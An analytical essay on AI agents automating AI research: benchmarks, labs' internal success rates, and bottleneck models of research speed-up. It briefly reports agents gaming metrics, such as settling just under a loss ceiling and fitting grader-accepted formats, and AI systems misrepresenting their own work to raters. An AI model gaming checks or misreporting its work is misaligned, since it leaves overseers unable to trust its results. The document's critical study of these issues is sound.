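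People who think the contest matters point first to Muon, an optimizer adopted by the developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. *Aster* (2026), which describes one of the agent-assisted records, calls it the most notable of several groundbreaking advances from the contest. METR suggests that Muon could transfer because its benefit grows with scale, but Wen and colleagues measured a benefit that shrinks as scale increases. Kimi K2's developers evidently thought Muon was worth using, but they used a modified version, and the fact that they adopted it doesn't show how much compute it saved.

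Gundlach compared training curves and found that the speedrun's gains looked similar at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger on the small model. In a parallel contest with a 350-million-parameter model, most of the progress came from scaling up what had worked on the smaller one. So the speedrun's gains as a whole are not specific to one model size, although 1.5 billion parameters is still small.

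*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* also argues that the speedrun is a realistic test because its records, like a lab's own improvements, range from new algorithms to code written for specific chips. A lab may need the skill that found a particular trick even if it has no use for the trick. The skill matters more to a forecaster, and the speedrun is fairly good evidence about one part of the job, finding an improvement when a quick and trustworthy score is available. It gives very little evidence about deciding whether to include an improvement in a training run that costs many millions of dollars.

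### Other people's changes, hidden harm and local knowledge

The starting code doesn't change during a test, but inside a lab colleagues keep changing the same training recipe, so a change that worked on Monday's version may do nothing on Friday's. The study of progress from 2012 to 2023 found that well-known improvements overlap considerably, and some conflict. Chen and colleagues took a program whose model an agent had shrunk from 50.3 million parameters to 14.1 million and asked for faster training. The time to reach the required quality fell by 21 percent, but the model grew by 25 percent. In another sequence the gains were compatible, and an agent cut the arithmetic per token by a further third without losing any of the earlier reduction in parameters. Nobody could have known which would happen without running the combination, and the number of possible combinations grows very fast as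 more people make changes.

A metric can also improve while something nobody measured gets worse. *Auto-Research Arena* guards against this by setting limits on other quantities. An agent shrinking the model, for example, had to keep the model's loss below a fixed ceiling. When Chen and colleagues varied that ceiling, a simple search ended just under it each time. With a ceiling of 1.05, it found a model with 18.9 million parameters and a loss of 1.0497. With a ceiling of 2.0, it found a far worse model, with 0.69 million parameters and a loss of 1.9963. This was within the instructions, but the same behaviour in a lab would worsen any quality that staff forgot to protect, such as how well the model handles a less common language. Running every evaluation on every change would catch more of the damage, but agents would lose the fast feedback that makes them effective.

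A frontier lab's training code is also orders of magnitude longer than the 630 lines Karpathy's agent had to understand, and not everything that matters is written in it. Suppose a setting looks wasteful but prevents a crash that occurs only on one cluster after three days of training, and the engineer who added it never wrote down why. An agent that removes the setting will see a faster run and a better score. A new employee might make the same mistake, but she would probably first ask a colleague, who might remember why the setting was added.

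### Where the match is close

People who find the tests informative can accept most of this and still argue that some lab work looks just like a test. A kernel has to produce the right output as fast as possible, and an engineer can check its output and speed within minutes. If she tests it at the sizes the lab really uses, scale is mostly no longer an issue. Rewriting a data loader and raising the number of requests a server handles are similar jobs. RE-Bench includes a kernel task, and as early as 2024 two models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each found a solution that beat those of all nine human experts. Many reports since then describe AI systems improving kernels and other heavily optimized code. METR cautions that these contributions are hard to compare with human effort and that successes are more likely to be reported.

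These tasks only partly resemble adjusting a training recipe, choosing a mix of data or tuning a reinforcement-learning setup. A small run gives a quick score for that work, but the lab still has to find out whether the gain survives at scale and alongside other changes. The tasks are a poor match for deciding what goes into the largest run, or working out why that run has gone wrong after two weeks. They are also a poor match for work where staff don't agree on what "better" means, such as improving the quality of a model's advice.

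These boundaries can change because labs can reshape work to suit agents, and Karpathy expects all of them to do so. In his plan, a swarm of agents tunes small models, the lab tries the most promising ideas on larger and larger models, and people contribute "on the edges". He calls this "just engineering" and argues that agents can improve any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate or has an efficient proxy. He has some evidence for this, since his agent found 20 useful changes in 700 experiments. Together, the changes made a larger model train 11 percent faster, although that model was still fairly small.

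Critics told Karpathy that he had reinvented AutoML, a set of methods that labs have used for years to search automatically for better designs and settings. He replied that those methods were useless by comparison because his agent can write arbitrary code and learn from its experiments. A classical tuner later tied with an agent on Karpathy's own script, which is evidence against his claim. But the same tuner came last in *Auto-Research Arena*, where it reduced the model to 26.4 million parameters, while agents using Claude Opus 5 reached between 13.2 and 17.8 million. The tuner fell behind because big reductions required redesigning the model, which it couldn't do. The freedom to write code therefore seems to matter when reaching the target requires a new structure.

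A lab that followed Karpathy's plan might score agents on the projected gain for a large model, based on runs at three smaller sizes, and reject any change that fails a long list of other checks. This would make much recipe work more like a starter-code task. People would still have to choose the checks and use expensive runs to confirm that the projections are accurate. That takes skill, but the same work could serve thousands of agent experiments.

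### Singularity-Bench

*Singularity-Bench* (late 2026) tries to narrow the gap between benchmark tasks and work inside a lab. Its own comparison of benchmarks rates RE-Bench as giving agents real freedom of design, but as only partly realistic and only partly representative of AI development. *Singularity-Bench* has one task for each of six layers of AI development. The agent gets a minimal codebase, 4 to 12 hours, up to 16 high-end GPUs and no internet access. It has to build a whole working system, which the testers compare with established human-built software or a published recipe on the same hardware.

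The layers include pretraining, post-training and, between them, mid-training, which prepares a model for reinforcement learning by training it on more selective data. The inference task is to build a server for a model with 320 billion parameters and run it on recorded traffic from coding agents. The harness is the program that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. The cluster task is to share 16 GPUs among 28 models. The best agent was Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code.

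| Layer | Human-built reference | Measure | Reference | Opus 5.5 | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | OLMo 2 recipe | Perplexity (lower is better) | 14.17 | 12.77 | 1.11 |
| Mid-training | PRISM recipe | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 31.9% | 1.82 |
| Post-training | Miles | Coding tasks solved | 53.9% | 53.3% | 0.99 |
| Inference | SGLang | Simulated income per GPU-hour | $8.18 | $11.52 | 1.41 |
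| Harness | Claude Code | Average task score | 0.438 | 0.468 | 1.07 |
| Cluster | NVIDIA Dynamo | Speed and completion of requests | 0.460 | 0.510 | 1.11 |

The overall index is the average of the relative scores, so a score of 1 means an agent matched the human-built systems on average. Opus 5.5 scored 1.25. The other ten agents averaged 0.60, including GPT-6.1 Sol at 0.97. Six of the eleven agents scored zero on inference.

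Opus 5.5's average is impressive, but it depends heavily on the mid-training task, without which it would be 1.14. Much of the mid-training gain came from teaching the model to finish its answers within the length limit and in formats the grader accepted, which a lab might value much less than the size of the gain suggests. The lead on the harness task comes from one additional bug fix. The inference result looks more solid. Opus 5.5 matched SGLang's typical speed and won by managing the queue, which cut the wait for the first piece of an answer from 12 seconds to about half a second among the slowest tenth of requests.

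The human baselines are also weaker than they sound, because no person spent 12 hours on these problems. SGLang has to serve many models and customers, while the agent built a server for one model and one kind of traffic. In pretraining, the OLMo 2 recipe lowers the learning rate only over the last 1.3 percent of the run, while Opus 5.5 lowered it over the last 40 percent. An expert fitting the recipe to a 12-hour run would probably have changed the schedule too.

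The benchmark widens the scope of the work considerably. Agents have to make the pieces of a large system fit together, and hidden tests make it harder to improve the score at the expense of everything else. They also have to deal with awkward hardware. In pretraining, the five agents that got compiled code running on the new GPUs achieved at least 1.5 times the computing speed of the five that didn't. But each task still has a single score and a deadline within the day, and the agent has no colleagues. *Singularity-Bench* also acknowledges that its tasks are smaller than the real work.

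The benchmark's task is also less incremental than work inside a lab. A lab that already runs SGLang would ask an engineer to improve it, whereas the benchmark asks the agent to replace a crude server with one as good as SGLang. One of the benchmark's side experiments shows how much this difference matters. Working alone, GPT-6.1 Sol replaced the supplied server's design within the first hour and eventually earned $9.70 per GPU-hour. When the testers required it to delegate to other agents, it assigned them small patches to the existing design, accepted one helper's advice that a rewrite wasn't a safe change, and earned $2.09. An engineer at a lab would rarely be free to rebuild the server in an hour, because other teams' software depends on it.

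## How do agents perform on the labs' own research work?

Until September 2026, people outside the labs mostly had to guess from tests how well agents handle lab researchers' requests. That month, OpenAI published success rates for real tasks from its research staff, and updated them in November. In October, its agents completed 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Earlier that year, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 97 percent of its RE-Bench runs, on problems that also take an expert about a day.

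### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI sorted the tasks by its estimate of how long a person would have needed, and used another AI agent to judge whether each succeeded. OpenAI's November update gives these rates for tasks that agents completed on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents are more useful than these figures suggest, because a researcher can step in when a task is going wrong. In the six months covered by the September report, a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that was still true in October, the 35 percent that succeeded unaided were less than half of all the successes, so more than 70 percent of these tasks succeeded with or without help. But the help could be anything from a one-line reminder to an afternoon of repairs,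 since both count as interventions.

OpenAI's researchers seem to value the agents' help. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports an internal poll in which 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the company's latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. OpenAI's staff are hardly neutral judges of its models, but they know how often the agents fail.

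The September rates exclude every task whose outcome the classifier found uncertain. Suppose 30 of every 100 tasks were excluded and agents succeeded on 46 percent of the other 70. Their success rate over all 100 could then be from 32 percent, if every excluded task failed, to 62 percent, if every one succeeded. The excluded tasks are probably not a random sample, because a script runs or crashes within minutes, while it may take months to learn whether a recommendation to drop an architecture was right. The tasks OpenAI could score are therefore likely to resemble starter-code tasks more than the excluded tasks do.

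OpenAI warns that part of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. They may have learned which jobs aren't worth handing over, which would make the agents seem to have improved more than they did, or they may have started handing over harder jobs, which would hide some of the improvement.

The amount of work that agents attempt has grown. In mid-August they ran for 3.1 workdays for each workday of human labour. The November figure is 5.7 workdays per researcher, up from 0.5 in May, but Infobae gives it per calendar day, so it isn't directly comparable with August's. Someone who works five days a week supplies 5/7 of a workday per calendar day, so 5.7 becomes 8.0 agent-workdays per human workday. For someone who works 50 hours a week, it becomes 6.4. Either way, the ratio at least doubled in about two months. The same conversion turns May's 0.5 into 0.7 or less,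 which fits OpenAI's statement that before June, agents ran for less time than people worked. Runtime measures effort rather than results, since an agent that spends all night failing at a job adds as much runtime as one that spends all night finishing it.

### The 80 percent horizon

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam drew a sceptical conclusion from the September data. He used METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task a model can handle. METR estimates how long people need for each task in a set, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts the model will succeed 80 percent of the time.

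Naam pointed out that OpenAI's agents succeeded without intervention on only 86 percent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimated that their 80 percent horizon, the length of task they can complete 80 percent of the time, was roughly 15 minutes for January to July and about the same for July alone. On METR's own tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80 percent horizon of about three hours. Naam concluded that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest.

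In November, Naam repeated the exercise in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's new data and a similar chart from Google DeepMind. He found an 80 percent horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment because some requests may have been ambiguous or impossible and some failures may have come from broken tools.

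OpenAI's rates for the longer tasks allow a rough check. The usual curve is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls. Two points are enough to fix the curve. If a typical task is 2.8 hours long in the shorter band and 5.7 hours in the longer one (the midpoints on a logarithmic scale), b is 1.0 in March and 0.66 in October, and the horizons are as follows.

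| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80 percent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The calculation uses none of the short tasks, yet its 80 percent horizons are close to Naam's. Rounding in the published percentages could shift either horizon by about four minutes, so the 80 percent horizon may not have grown between March and October. But the 50 percent horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in those seven months, doubling about every five months. Agents got much better at long tasks that they used to fail, but barely improved on the short tasks that they mostly completed already.

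Naam seems right that OpenAI can't give an agent much more than 15 minutes of work and expect it to succeed unaided four times out of five. That doesn't mean the agents barely improved. Whether the 80% or the 50% horizon matters more depends on how much work a failure creates. A researcher might delegate a two-hour job at even odds if they could spot a failure at a glance, but might not if finding the mistake would take an hour.

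An 80 percent threshold is also sensitive to failures unrelated to difficulty. If one request in ten is impossible to complete because the researcher worded it badly or a tool was down, an agent has to complete 89 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. Naam tried to correct for this and says the correction makes little difference to his conclusions, though its size is uncertain.

Naam also argues that fully autonomous research would require an AI system to string together a great many tasks reliably. OpenAI's figures show that long jobs are harder than short ones, but by much less than simple multiplication predicts. An agent with an independent 86 percent chance of getting through each quarter-hour of a five-hour job would finish the job 5 percent of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The actual rate for jobs of about that length was 13 percent in March and 35 percent in October. The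 actual rates are higher because agents can notice some of their mistakes and go back, and because a badly worded request lowers the chance of success once, not in every quarter-hour.

The comparison with benchmarks is the weakest part of Naam's case. METR's task lengths reflect how long a skilled generalist programmer takes, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher 15 minutes might therefore count as two and a half hours on METR's scale, which would remove most of the gap with Mythos Preview. His November article puts the gap at 33 times for OpenAI, so a tenfold difference in speed would still leave a factor of about three. But the benchmark side of that comparison was not measured directly. It relies on a rule of thumb for converting a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general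 ability, into a time horizon.

OpenAI said in its September report that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Extending the October curve to a two-day task gives an unaided success rate of about 21 percent. That is compatible with OpenAI's claim, because the definition allows for human direction and doesn't require the system to succeed most of the time. Such a system would probably still need a lot of supervision.

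### Is success highest where the work looks like a test?

OpenAI also broke its success rates down by type of work. The figures below come from its own summary, TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Some cover broad categories and others narrower tasks, so they may overlap.

| Kind of work | Completed without help |
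|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

At OpenAI, agents have the lowest success rate on inference and serving code and the highest on monitoring, which involves no optimization. If agents did best on work that resembles a starter-code optimization task, this order would be nearly reversed. Making a server handle more requests is one of the closest matches between lab work and the tests, and Claude Opus 5.5 beat an established human-built server at it on *Singularity-Bench*.

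Even if agents are very good at optimization, one reason for this order could be that monitoring tasks are probably shorter. On the October curve, a 79 percent success rate corresponds to a task of about 18 minutes and a 25 percent rate to one of nearly 12 hours. The average request for serving code seems unlikely to be that long, so length probably explains only part of the difference.

The standard of success may also vary by task. A researcher who gets a plausible answer to a technical question may accept it and move on, and the record would then look like a success. If serving code doesn't run, the failure is obvious. The classifier could therefore score agents more leniently when they explain things than when they build them.

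"Writing code for inference and serving" may include work other than making it faster, such as adding support for a new model, changing how requests are logged or repairing something that broke overnight. These jobs involve existing code but have no numerical score to improve. Success on tests might also not carry over because, as METR suggests, agents may find good solutions to textbook problems without being able to improve highly optimized code. A lab's serving code is presumably well optimized already.

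The lack of a trustworthy score makes failure more expensive. An agent that succeeds on 35 percent of its attempts would, if the attempts were independent, succeed at least once in four tries 82 percent of the time. On a starter-code task, a program can run all four, score them and keep the best, so the three failures cost only computing time. In a lab, a researcher may have to read all four to find out which one works, and by then might have done the job herself. (Real attempts are not independent, since an agent that misunderstands a task once will often misunderstand it again.)

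OpenAI's categories show convincingly that agents' success depends on the kind of work, and that one overall percentage would omit most of what a forecaster needs. They can't show whether starter-code tests predict performance, because they classify tasks by subject rather than form. A more useful breakdown would record whether the researcher supplied working code, whether a program could score the result, and whether the change was still in use a month later. The categories also cover only delegated work. If agents succeed at half of the tasks they're given but researchers keep the hardest problems for themselves, agents can do much less than half of the research.

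### Anthropic's index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, is meant to measure AI's part in all of the company's research, including work people still do themselves. It uses the AL0-to-AL5 automation scale from Epoch AI's task list. At AL4, one level below full autonomy, Claude "leads" the work under human supervision. Anthropic says that under 1 percent of its AI R&D was at that level in February and 26 percent in August.

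*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes this as work that AI completed autonomously with only high-level human supervision. But Anthropic's graph shows no work at the fully autonomous level. Naam reads it as showing that Claude "collaborates" or "leads" in more than 90 percent of R&D tasks. Subtracting the 26 percent at "leads" puts nearly two thirds of the work at "collaborates", where people and Claude share it.

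Anthropic's 26 percent is the share of all work that an agent leads, while OpenAI's 46 percent is how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. The same lab could have both figures. For example, if researchers delegated 57 percent of their work, all of it in two-to-four-hour tasks, and agents completed 46 percent of that without help, agents would have done about 26 percent of the total.

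The steep rise at Anthropic partly reflects where the line between levels falls. Suppose that in February Claude did most of a typical data-cleaning job but a researcher had to step in twice a day, and that by August she stepped in only twice a week. The job would move from "collaborates" to "leads" and start counting toward the 26 percent, although Claude's share of the labour may have changed only modestly. If many jobs approach the line together, they will cross it at about the same time, as agents' runs did with RE-Bench's pass marks.

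Claude produced the ratings, as Anthropic notes. If they were equally inflated every month, the 26 percent would be too high, but this could hardly explain the rise from under 1 percent. A bias that grew as the work became more polished would be more worrying. Chan, Winter and colleagues say one weakness of current AI systems is that they misrepresent their own work, and a better model may write a more persuasive account of a task that a person had to fix. OpenAI's classifier could be misled in the same way. Either company could test this by having researchers rate a random sample of their own projects and comparing their ratings with the automated ones.

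Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed and as good as OpenAI's. The complaint is reasonable, since the share of work led by Claude doesn't measure how often Claude fails when it leads. A lab could raise that share by trusting its agents more, even if their work didn't improve.

### Debugging, judgement and ideas

Agents still fail at some problems that lab staff solve routinely. Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

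OpenAI's difficult cases may mostly be silent bugs, which Owen's interviewees also struggled with, where the agent has to work out whether anything is wrong at all. A job that won't start on the cluster, by contrast, usually leaves an error message, and someone has probably met the same error before. This may explain why attendance at OpenAI's office hours is declining and why colleagues of the people who wrote the September report say coding agents excel at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure.

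According to TechRadar, OpenAI's researchers also report that agents are weak in research judgement and experiment planning, not only in software quality and reliability. Some staff told the company that agents lack "research taste", a sense of which questions and results are worth pursuing, and produce "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone runs it at a larger scale.

Some evidence points the other way. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite research in which AI systems predicted more accurately than experts which research ideas would work, and other work in which the systems were better at choosing the next step. They add that this was true only in some situations. Predicting which of several written proposals will succeed is a narrower skill than coming up with a proposal worth testing, and a system could be good at it while producing dull ideas of its own. Such a system could still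 be valuable to a lab with more ideas than it has the chips to test.

OpenAI asked the people who built two of its recent models where the central ideas had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they named and said that models had helped implement those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the November report, pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a modification. For both models, the post-training and safety-monitoring researchers credited people with all the ideas.

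People don't reliably know where their ideas came from, and they may be reluctant to credit a tool with the interesting part of their job. Even so, the second pretraining researcher's story is informative. Someone had an idea that didn't quite work, and an agent found the change that made it work. In a record of edits, that change would look like a small improvement to existing code, much like what agents do on a starter-code task, but it may have decided whether the idea went into the model. One pretraining researcher told OpenAI that he or she was still better than the models at recognizing promising ideas, but had no confidence that this would last.

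*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents on two whole research questions outside a lab. The questions came from unpublished work, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions turned out similarly.

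Two questions are far too few to give a success rate, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers a question they have worked on themselves. But unlike most of the labs' figures, the study distinguishes completing the work from answering the question well enough for people who know the subject to accept the result. A classifier looking for working code and completed experiments might well have counted much of this work as successful.

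## If agents took over this work, how much faster would research go?

Suppose that in a few years agents do all the incremental code work at a lab, reliably and ten times as fast as people. Research as a whole would speed up by much less than ten times, because everything else would take as long as before.

### The bottleneck formula

Take a project that needs T hours of work. Agents can do a share f of it, and they do it s times faster, so that part now takes fT/s hours. The rest still takes (1 − f)T. The overall speed-up is the old time divided by the new time:

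speed-up = T / ((1 − f)T + fT/s) = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program gets when only part of it can run on many processors at once.

If agents do half of a 100-hour project ten times faster, the project takes 5 + 50 = 55 hours, a speed-up of about 1.8. If they do 90 percent of it ten times faster, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 hours, a speed-up of about 5.3. Even if the agents finished their share instantly, the remaining work would limit the speed-up to 2 in the first case and 10 in the second.

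| Share of the work agents take over | Overall speed-up if they are ten times faster | If they are instant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75 percent | 3.1 | 4 |
| 90 percent | 5.3 | 10 |

Before coding agents arrived, improving code that already worked probably took between a tenth and a half of research staff hours, and engineering of all kinds took half to three quarters of a hands-on researcher's time. So agents could leave the pace of research almost unchanged or triple it, depending on which of this work they can do.

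When agents take over only a small share of the work, making them faster adds little. At 50 percent, going from ten times faster to instant raises the overall speed by only a tenth. When the share is large, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the predicted speed-up. With instant agents, raising the share from 90 to 95 percent doubles the speed-up from 10 to 20 times. Predicting a very large acceleration therefore requires a precise estimate of how much work is left for people, which nobody has.

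The value of s also has to account for the time people spend checking the agent's work. Four of Owen's eight interviewees pointed out that someone has to inspect an unreliable system's work. If checking a job takes a quarter as long as doing it by hand, s can't be more than 4, however fast the agent is. Automating half of the work then gives a speed-up of at most 1.6.

### What the formula assumes

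The 55-hour figure assumes that people who no longer have to write code can spend the time on the remaining work, which is reasonable for a researcher who does both. But suppose a lab has five people who only write code and five who only plan experiments and interpret results. Agents could replace the first five without helping the other five finish projects faster. Unless the coders can learn the other job, the lab gets the same amount of research from half as many people. Extra staff also can't shorten some of the remaining steps. Training runs can take three months or more, as Chan, Winter and colleagues point out, although a lab can improve the same model repeatedly through post-training while it waits.

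The formula also assumes that a lab needs each kind of work in fixed proportions. In practice, people do more of whatever becomes easier. A researcher who can test thirty ideas with the effort that three used to take may spend less time deciding which to test. Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. At σ = 0, neither can replace the other, as with cars and steering wheels. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1, and a shortage of one eventually limits output however plentiful the other is. They are substitutes if σ is above 1, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

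With substitution, the formula becomes

speed-up = ((1 − f) + f × s^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1))

where f is the share of hours before the agents arrive. Setting σ to 0 gives the bottleneck formula again, and as σ approaches 1 the speed-up approaches s^f.

| σ | f = 0.5, ten times faster | f = 0.5, instant | f = 0.9, ten times faster | f = 0.9, instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 6.8 | 100 |
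| 1 | 3.2 | no limit | 7.9 | no limit |

The choice of σ changes the result by less than a factor of two if agents are ten times faster, but it matters more than anything else if their speed is almost unlimited. This is why people who forecast modest gains can mostly ignore substitution, while it comes up constantly in debates about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months.

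Diminishing returns reduce these gains. If the researcher chose her first three ideas well, the other twenty-seven are probably worse. Some kinds of improvement are also limited in size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of kernels running at 50 percent efficiency, which can become at most twice as fast. Its lead author, Tom Cunningham of METR, and his co-authors expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making inference faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing architectures.

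They show that uneven help of this kind can produce a "growth spurt" that then stalls. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and agents can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient makes training 1.8 times more efficient overall, and further improvements to it can never raise the overall gain above 2 times. This is the same bottleneck formula, applied to a model's compute instead of a project's hours. A lab could therefore see a burst of progress from agents that optimize code and wrongly expect it to continue.

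f may grow over time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the share of research tasks that only people can do as shrinking by μ percent for every 1 percent improvement in AI technology. If μ were 0.5, an invented figure, a hundredfold improvement would shrink that share from 50 percent to 5 percent and raise the limit in the bottleneck formula from 2 to 20. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it can't show whether a chip shortage would prevent this.

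### Can more labour make up for a shortage of chips?

Faster coding doesn't give a lab more chips to run experiments on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10 percent of its 2024 R&D compute for final training runs and the other 90 percent for experiments and other training that didn't directly contribute to a released model. It also cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training frontier models.

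Suppose, then, that a third of what goes into research is labour and the rest is compute. The earlier formulas assume that time freed in one kind of work can go to another, but a lab can't turn spare labour into chips. If labour grows m-fold and compute stays the same, research effort grows by a factor of

(1/3 × m^((σ − 1)/σ) + 2/3)^(σ/(σ − 1))

As σ approaches 1, this approaches m^(1/3). If agents multiplied the labour by 900, the results would be as follows:

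| σ between labour and compute | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 9.7 times |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate σ for frontier labs. The method relies on changes in the price of compute relative to researchers' wages. If the price of compute halves relative to wages and labs respond by using twice as much compute per researcher, σ is 1. If they use four times as much, σ is 2, and if they don't change the ratio, σ is 0.

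Their baseline model suggests that labour and compute are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop AI from speeding up its own development. But their alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, puts σ at about 0, meaning that labour can barely substitute for compute. If a lab's research compute and its largest training run both grow a hundredfold, each researcher has far more compute but can run no more experiments close to the size of the largest run than before.

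Which of the two models is right depends on how much a lab can learn from small experiments. Chan, Winter and colleagues consider this unsettled. Small runs may be a poor guide to what works at ever larger scales, but researchers already extrapolate from very small ones and might learn to do it better. More efficient algorithms don't solve the problem by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and frontier training runs by the same proportion. If the lab uses the saved compute for a bigger frontier run, its experiments have to grow too.

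Before anyone had an estimate, both sides argued partly from analogy. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that inputs elsewhere in the economy are often complements, and that AI research is probably similar. If so, software alone would accelerate research only until compute ran short. On the other side, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* accepts that fixed compute and months-long training runs would slow progress, but argues that there are plausible ways around both.

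Whitfill and Wu's estimates haven't settled the argument. They warn that their measures of wages and research compute are limited by the available data, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which both co-authored, calls the findings inconclusive. Applying any constant σ to a 900-fold increase in labour is also risky, because the data come from labs whose mix of staff and chips changed far less abruptly.

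Randomly giving some research teams extra labour and others extra compute would provide better evidence. Cunningham and his co-authors suggest this but acknowledge that it would be expensive. Labs could reduce the cost by using AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If most managers said that doubling their researchers would achieve almost nothing without more compute, that would be decent evidence for a low σ.

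Labs have to test changes to the data mix or the optimizer at increasing model sizes, so a shortage of chips limits this work more than it limits kernel work, which saves chip time. If an agent proposed a hundred data or optimizer changes a day, the lab would still need enough chips to test them.

### What researchers expected

When Owen asked his eight interviewees how much agents would help, he showed them two tests. In one, the agent gets a model's codebase and trained parameters, replaces the attention mechanism with a sparse version, fine-tunes the model and evaluates it. In the other, it has to find a bug that appears when operations on a chip run at the same time. The first test represents prototype engineering and the second represents debugging. Neither is a starter-code optimization task, because the agent doesn't have to improve a metric as much as it can.

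Five of the eight thought that agents able to do the first kind of work would significantly accelerate AI R&D, and six thought so of the second. The bottleneck formula gives a speed-up of at most 2.5 times for the interviewee who expected such agents to take over 60 percent of his or her time. The limit is 1.05 times for the one who expected them to save only hours or days in a multi-month project, if that means three days out of 60. The two were imagining the same agent but disagreed about how much of research is well-defined implementation.

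The two interviewees who were most pessimistic about automation over the next five years also doubted that solving the tests would speed up research much. One of Owen's interviewees thought a productivity gain of 20 to 50 percent from an AI assistant was optimistic. By the formula, if even an instant assistant could raise productivity by only 50 percent, it would be taking over only a third of the work. The same person thought that an AI system that replaced researchers instead of assisting them could suddenly speed up research much more. Another interviewee warned that the effect on research could be much larger or smaller than the hours saved would suggest.

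Three of Owen's interviewees raised compute as a practical obstacle, suggesting that if agents need a lot of it, a lab may prefer to use its spare chips for experiments and larger models. A former lab employee interviewed by Field and colleagues in 2025 was less worried about the cost, because $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. But compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 of that study's 25 interviews, and data in five. Fifteen of the 25 interviewees also distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder to automate.

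Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked about a far more extreme case. In March 2024, its interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that each person at the company had been replaced with 30 AI copies, equally skilled and able to think 30 times faster. The company would then have 900 times as much labour of every kind, including planning and management. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate, and the company would have enough extra compute to run the copies.

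The researchers estimated how much faster one of their own past projects would have gone, and how quickly the field would make several years' worth of ordinary progress. Here are their answers as speed-ups:

| Researcher | A past project | AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times for 3 years' worth of progress, 3 times for 30 years' worth |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times for 5 years' worth |
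| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps far more | 20 times for 60 years' worth |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times for 3 years' worth, about 3 times for 10 years' worth |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 times for 3 years' worth, 5 to 10 times for 10 years' worth |

Forethought summarizes the overall estimates as a speed-up of 2 to 20 times. If labour is a third of research input and progress is proportional to research effort, that range corresponds to a σ between about 0.64 and 1.15. Most of the interviewees' answers imply that labour can partly replace compute, though not very well, but they didn't describe it in these terms. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the speed-up to grow over time, while researcher 4 expected it to shrink.

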